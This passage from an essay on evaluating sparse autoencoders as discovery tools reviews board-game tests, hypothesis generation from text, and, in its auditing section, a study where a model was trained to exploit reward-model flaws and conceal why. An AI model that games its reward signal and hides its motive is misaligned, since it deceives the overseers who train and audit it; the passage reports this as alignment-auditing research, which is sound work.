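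These choices favour common concepts, which SAEs capture better than rare ones. Templeton and colleagues found with Claude 3 Sonnet that the rarer a concept is, the wider an SAE must be to have a latent for it. A high score on common concepts is therefore likely to overstate how many rare ones the SAE has found.

One could reply that a benchmark only has to rank SAEs correctly, even if the scores themselves are too high. But a biased list can get the ranking wrong too. Imagine a model with 1,000 common concepts and 9,000 rare ones, and two SAEs that recover different shares of them:

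| SAE | Common concepts recovered | Rare concepts recovered | All concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 35% |

A test limited to common concepts would rank A above B, although B recovers nearly twice as many concepts. We don't know whether real SAEs involve this trade-off, but such a test could not reveal it.

AxBench comes closer to random sampling, since Wu and colleagues sampled its concepts from published labels for SAE latents. But the sample leaves out any concept that the SAE missed or that the language model writing the labels couldn't describe. Wu and colleagues also say that the labels are often skewed towards concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones. A fairer sample would be hard to construct because, as they note, there is no true list of a model's features.

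SAEBench's results give another reason to doubt that rankings carry over to new concepts. Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on SCR on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Sparse probing, absorption and TPP, which also depend on labelled concepts, showed substantially different patterns on the two models too. If a ranking can change between models when the concepts stay the same, it may not hold for concepts outside the list.

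Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's weak representation of the concepts, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma. That is reasonable for choosing an SAE to work with familiar concepts in a capable model. But if they are right, the rankings depend on how strongly a model represents the tested concepts. Even a capable model may represent an unexpected variable weakly, and then the Gemma rankings may be a poor guide to which SAE would find it.

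## How could discovery be scored, and what have such tests found?

An unknown concept, in the sense that Peng and colleagues use, only has to be unknown to the person using the tool. An evaluator can therefore score discovery by hiding a known answer from the user and checking whether the user finds it. The evaluator can also count what the user missed, which is impossible when no one knows the answer. In that case, the evaluator can wait for the user to propose an answer and then test it on fresh data.

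### Board games with a known state

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), several of whom later worked on SAEBench, trained SAEs on two small language models, one for chess and one for Othello. The models had learned only from lists of moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of nearly every piece from its activations. The researchers can work out the true board from the moves, so they know the correct values of variables that the SAE received no labels for.

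Their coverage score uses a list of board properties, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, it takes the highest F1 score that any single latent achieves as a detector, then averages over the list:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\,\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

Here $G$ is the list of properties, and in $\phi_{i,t}$, latent $i$ counts as on when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For chess, the main list has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

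The second score, board reconstruction, combines latents. On 1,000 games, the researchers record which properties are true at least 95% of the time when each latent fires. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any latent associated with that property fires, and compute the F1 score of the predicted board.

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and three latents respond to it in different openings. They fire on 40, 35 and 30 of those positions, with at least one firing on 90, and they never fire elsewhere. The best single latent has a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57, so the coverage score for a knight on f3 is 0.57. Together, the three latents have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95.

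The best results show the same pattern:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs preserved most of the information about the board, but usually not in one clean latent per property. The random model did very badly, unlike in Heap and colleagues' study of automated interpretability, where random models often scored about as well as trained ones. This is probably because a random network still represents each move consistently, but a piece's position depends on many earlier moves.

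SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones had better coverage and reconstruction when scored against the answer key.

How much the researchers' list limits the test depends on the concepts being scored. The list of piece positions is complete, so a low score there reflects a real gap. Karvonen and colleagues also scored strategic ideas in chess, such as pins, which they chose from their own knowledge and from earlier research on AlphaZero. They acknowledge that this second list may leave out relevant concepts.

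The wording of a list can also hide a discovery. The latents typically track facts from the point of view of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". A latent for "my king" would seem wrong on many of Black's turns if the list used only "white" and "black". The researchers knew about this pattern from earlier work on Othello, so they used only activations from just before White's moves. Without that knowledge, they would have penalised the latents that best matched the model.

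The evaluator also uses the answer key to pick the best latent, as in SynthSAEBench. Coverage therefore shows that a latent for the knight exists among thousands, but not that a reader would notice it. In a stricter test, a reader without the answer key would study the latents and write down what she thinks the model tracks. The evaluator would then compare her notes with the board.

### Keeping a concept out of training

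A test can also leave a concept out of the SAE's training data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* trained an SAE on DINOv3 embeddings of images from the ten-class Imagenette dataset, leaving out one class, tench. The omission had little effect on the overall result. To match a class, the paper ranks latents by F1 score and combines the best ones into a unit that counts as active only when all of its latents fire.

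The choice of classes makes the test easy. Imagenette's other classes include churches, parachutes and petrol pumps, so a latent for fish in general, or even for wet animals, could pick out the tench. In the paper's theory, a unit separates a concept if it fires on every example of the concept and on none of the other images in the data, but it may still respond to a large region of activation space where none of those images lie. A unit that perfectly separates tench from nine unrelated classes might therefore also fire on carp.

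A harder version would withhold one of several similar fish and report the score for that fish alone. The user also wouldn't know which fish was missing, so they couldn't use photographs of it to choose the unit.

### Checking finds on fresh data

The headline study addresses a question whose answer was not known in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called HypotheSAEs, which uses a regression on the latents to predict a target such as clicks. The regression sets most weights to zero, leaving 20 latents, which GPT-4o then describes.

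The check uses only the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini reads texts not used in the earlier steps and marks which ones contain each concept. A regression on all 20 concepts then tests whether each one still predicts the target after controlling for the others. To correct for running 20 tests, Movva and colleagues require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

They studied three questions: which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks, what predicts a restaurant review's rating, and what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress. The baselines were BERTopic, which clusters texts into topics; NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model name its units; and HypoGeniC, which prompts a language model with labelled examples.

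| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Confirmed out of 60 | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Chance can't explain the 45 successes. If none of the 60 concepts had any real association with its target, about 0.15 would pass on average. The size of the training sets doesn't explain the whole gap either. Movva and colleagues limited NLParam and HypoGeniC to 20,000 examples to keep costs down, but the headline data fitted within that limit, and both methods still did much worse on it.

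The count of confirmed concepts is still a rough measure of discovery because it can include the same idea twice. Two of the 15 concepts for headlines are a reference to being surprised and a surprising action or outcome, which most readers would call one idea. Predictive accuracy can reward concepts that reveal little. HypoGeniC's 20 concepts together predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the SAE's, but HypoGeniC's strongest concepts included disappointment with the overall experience, which almost restates a low rating.

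A confirmed concept may already be known, so Movva and colleagues tested whether their concepts added anything to earlier findings. For the speeches, an earlier study had published 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. These phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant concepts from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used language models gave an AUC of 0.59. Adding the SAE's 15 hypotheses raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

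This is strong evidence that the concepts add predictive information to those lists. But it doesn't show that the concepts would surprise an expert. The ones for speeches include Republicans discussing illegal immigration and Democrats criticising tax breaks for the wealthy.

### Why the label needs its own check

A latent can predict clicks while its label does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Let $Z$ record whether the latent fires, $\hat{Z}$ whether the text contains the labelled concept, and $S$ the difference in the average target between texts with and without it, ignoring sign. For a target between 0 and 1,

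$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}.$$

Suppose a headline wins 60% of its comparisons when the latent fires and 48% when it doesn't, so $S(Z)$ is 0.12. Suppose also that the latent is inactive on 90% of headlines and the concept is absent from 90%. If the label's precision and recall are both 0.95, the limit is 0.05/0.9 = 0.056, so the concept's difference must be at least 0.064. If they are both 0.85, the limit is 0.167, which is more than 0.12, so the concept's difference may be zero.

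The confirmed headline concepts had differences of 0.09 to 0.26, so many labels would have to be very accurate for this guarantee to help. In practice, the concepts have to be tested on fresh data.

Testing also has to scale with the number of candidates. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) advocates large-scale testing alongside large-scale hypothesis generation, and it treats training an SAE on outside text as the step that generates the hypotheses. If a researcher tested 65,536 latents at the usual 0.05 level, about 3,300 would pass by chance even if none had a real association.

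An association can also be real but uninteresting. For example, reviews of expensive restaurants might mention wine more often and give higher ratings, so "mentions wine" would predict the rating without revealing much about diners. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that researchers can account for a factor such as price when they select latents, but they still have to name the factor themselves.

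In another test, Movva and colleagues labelled each Wikipedia article 1 if it belonged to any of five topics and 0 otherwise, then gave each method the articles and labels but not the topics. The SAE's concepts matched the topics with an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for each of the other two methods. On bills from Congress, the SAE only narrowly beat BERTopic, 0.67 to 0.65.

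Such a test also shows how a method falls short. On the Wikipedia articles, HypotheSAEs recovered two of the five topics exactly. One of its other concepts, New York State highways, was narrower than the hidden topic, which covered roads throughout the Northeast.

### Finding differences and odd pairings in text

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) work without a target variable. They feed documents to one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record each latent's highest value in each document. They can then look for latents that fire more often in one collection than in another, or pairs of latents that tend to fire in the same documents.

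In one experiment, researchers compared answers from xAI's Grok-4 with those from nine other leading models. The SAE's latents suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often. A language model then checked every answer and found this behaviour 20 percentage points more often in Grok-4's answers than in the others. Across several comparisons, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average than those from two methods based only on language models, and those methods cost two to eight times as much.

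Kempf and colleagues found no such general advantage when they compared similar methods. The studies agree that SAEs tend to reveal specific features of the text, while language models tend to reveal broader ones. Jiang and colleagues also found that more of the SAE's hypotheses than the baselines' held up, as a share of the total, when they compared one model with many others, but that the shares were similar when they compared two collections. Kempf and colleagues studied only pairs of models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

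For pairs of latents, Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 1 when two things always occur together and 0 when they are unrelated:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

Suppose that in 1,000 texts, a latent for Croatian fires on 10 and a latent for emojis fires on 20, including those 10. The score is ln(0.01/0.0002)/(−ln 0.01) = 3.91/4.61 = 0.85. Jiang and colleagues keep high-scoring pairs whose labels are barely related in meaning, because a link between related labels such as "dog" and "pet" is expected.

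In one test, researchers hid 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others explained the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE method recovered the planted pairings. When the researchers shuffled the texts, a language model that read them all and listed correlations found the pairings in some runs but not others.

This is a good template for a benchmark because the answers are rare, unknown to the method and easy to check. But the researchers knew which pairs to look for in the output. An SAE with 65,536 latents has more than two billion possible pairs, so a score should also count how many false or trivial pairs a user must read before reaching the planted ones.

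The method also led to a discovery in real training data. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open chatbot, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts often occurred with a latent for hope in the responses. Many responses to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct", a pattern the language-model baseline had missed.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by giving it new prompts that varied in five ways. Tulu-3 used the phrase, while a comparable Llama model never did. Tulu-3 was more likely to use it when a problem had several parts and a named character, even when the problem was about coding.

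This counts as a discovery because the researchers didn't have the answer in advance and new prompts confirmed it. The people who made the dataset knew part of it, since they had asked for the phrase as a matter of formatting, but it is less likely that anyone planned for the phrase to spread to coding. Counting repeated phrases might also have revealed it, so a simple count would be a useful baseline for this kind of search.

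### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran a more realistic test with a hidden answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training.

They first trained the chatbot on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal why it did so. The chatbot also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective rather than just a set of habits.

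Four teams who knew nothing about this investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to reward-model flaws and list over 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the flaws:

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | Inspected active latents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
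| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Combined latents with prompts that start the model's answer for it | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | Used similar prompts, then searched the data for keywords | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

Unlike the researchers who tested SHIFT, these auditors didn't know what they were looking for. But their times are poor evidence about SAEs. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. One member found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up, so Marks and colleagues made that person a separate team. Team 1's time is that of the fastest member of a larger group. Without an SAE, Team 3 still finished sooner than Team 2, and Team 4 had neither the training data nor the SAEs.

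In the fastest solution, the auditor used the SAE to find the invented documents in the training data. The auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents were active. One of them was also active on the invented documents. These were only 0.01% of 4.5 million sequences, or about 450, so finding them by reading at random would have been slow.

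Marks and colleagues later ran the same sentence through an ordinary semantic search, which uses embeddings to find texts with a similar meaning, and it found the same documents. The SAE was convenient here, but a simpler search tool would have been enough. They also identified other uses of SAEs that beat semantic search, but by then they already knew the answer, and an auditor who didn't might not have thought of the same queries.

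Team 3 also found useful clues in the model's answers. The team started the model's reply with a sentence about what the model should remember not to mention, then sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study on the flaws of such models. These clues were enough for a keyword search of the data. Marks and colleagues believe that Team 4 could in principle have solved the problem in a similar way, without access to the data.

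All three successful teams relied on documents that stated the answer outright. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data. If an objective came from slight tendencies across millions of examples, semantic search would have no single document to find, and the texts that activate a latent might also be harder to interpret.

The four teams differed in size and skill, so comparing them can't separate the value of a tool from the ability of its users. A stronger experiment would use several models with different hidden objectives and have each team audit some with an SAE and others without.

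### Counting what the SAE adds

Suppose such an experiment is complete, and that people using an SAE made 12 confirmed finds while people using a language model alone made 10. The SAE seems to be ahead by two. But if eight finds are the same, the SAE adds four to what the language model found, and the language model adds two to what the SAE found. If $A$ is the set of confirmed finds with the SAE and $B$ the set from the baseline, the number added is

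$$|A \setminus B| = |A \cup B| - |B| = 14 - 10 = 4.$$

This is the relevant number for someone who already has a language model and is considering an SAE, since the difference of two matters only to someone who must choose between them.

False finds also have a cost. Suppose the SAE produced 30 candidates, the language model produced 16, no false candidate came from both, and checking each one takes 20 minutes:

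| | Language model alone | SAE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 | 30 | 38 |
| Confirmed finds | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| False finds | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Checking time | 5.3 hours | 10 hours | 12.7 hours |
| Minutes per confirmed find | 32 | 50 | 54 |

Adding the SAE takes another 7.3 hours and yields four more finds, or one every 110 minutes. Whether that time is well spent depends on what the finds are. Four about formatting might not be worth a day's work, but one sign of deception would be. A fair comparison would also give the baseline another 7.3 hours. If people could find five more concepts in that time by rerunning the language model with different prompts, the SAE's four would no longer look impressive.

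The number of finds an SAE adds also depends on when two finds count as the same. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison of two Gemini models, the SAE revealed greater use of pipe and hyphen characters by one model, and the language model revealed greater use of tables. If the evaluator counted a pair like this as two finds instead of one, the SAE's contribution would rise from four to five, though no one would have learned more. The evaluator should therefore decide what counts as a match before seeing which method produced each find.

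The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many concepts both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same formula gives 12 × 10/8 = 15 findable concepts here, so only one would be missing. But it assumes that every concept is equally easy to find and that the two methods find concepts independently. If both tend to find the obvious concepts, as seems likely, the true number is higher. With planted answers, the evaluator already knows the total and doesn't need this estimate.

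### What a suite could automate

A benchmark suite could run much of this without human reviewers. It could plant correlations in text, at rates from one document in a hundred to one in a million, and record how rare a pattern has to be before each method misses it. It could also include collections with nothing planted in them, where any pattern a method reports is a false positive. A language model could label new texts for each proposed concept, as in HypotheSAEs, and ordinary software could calculate the statistics and record the costs.

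A suite could also check whether a latent reappears in other SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many widths on two embedding models. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with around 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 latents. Across SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

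These results are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, although the models, widths and matching rules differ. This check needs no list of concepts, but it doesn't measure whether a latent is unexpected, and it again favours common concepts.

Other parts need people. To show that a concept was new to the users, someone has to record what they expect before they see the results. For the speeches in Congress, political scientists could write down their predictions first, and an evaluator could then remove any SAE concept already on their lists. A language model is a poor substitute for these experts because it may have read the published studies.

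Testing a claim about what a model has learned usually requires an experiment designed for that claim. Jiang and colleagues could test Tulu-3's phrase only after working out which features of a prompt might trigger it, and a different finding would have required different prompts.

A suite also cannot keep reusing the same hidden objective. Marks and colleagues have published the answer to their game, so new auditors may already know it, and any language model trained on the paper may have learned it. Each new round needs a model with a different hidden objective and auditors who have not been told what it is.
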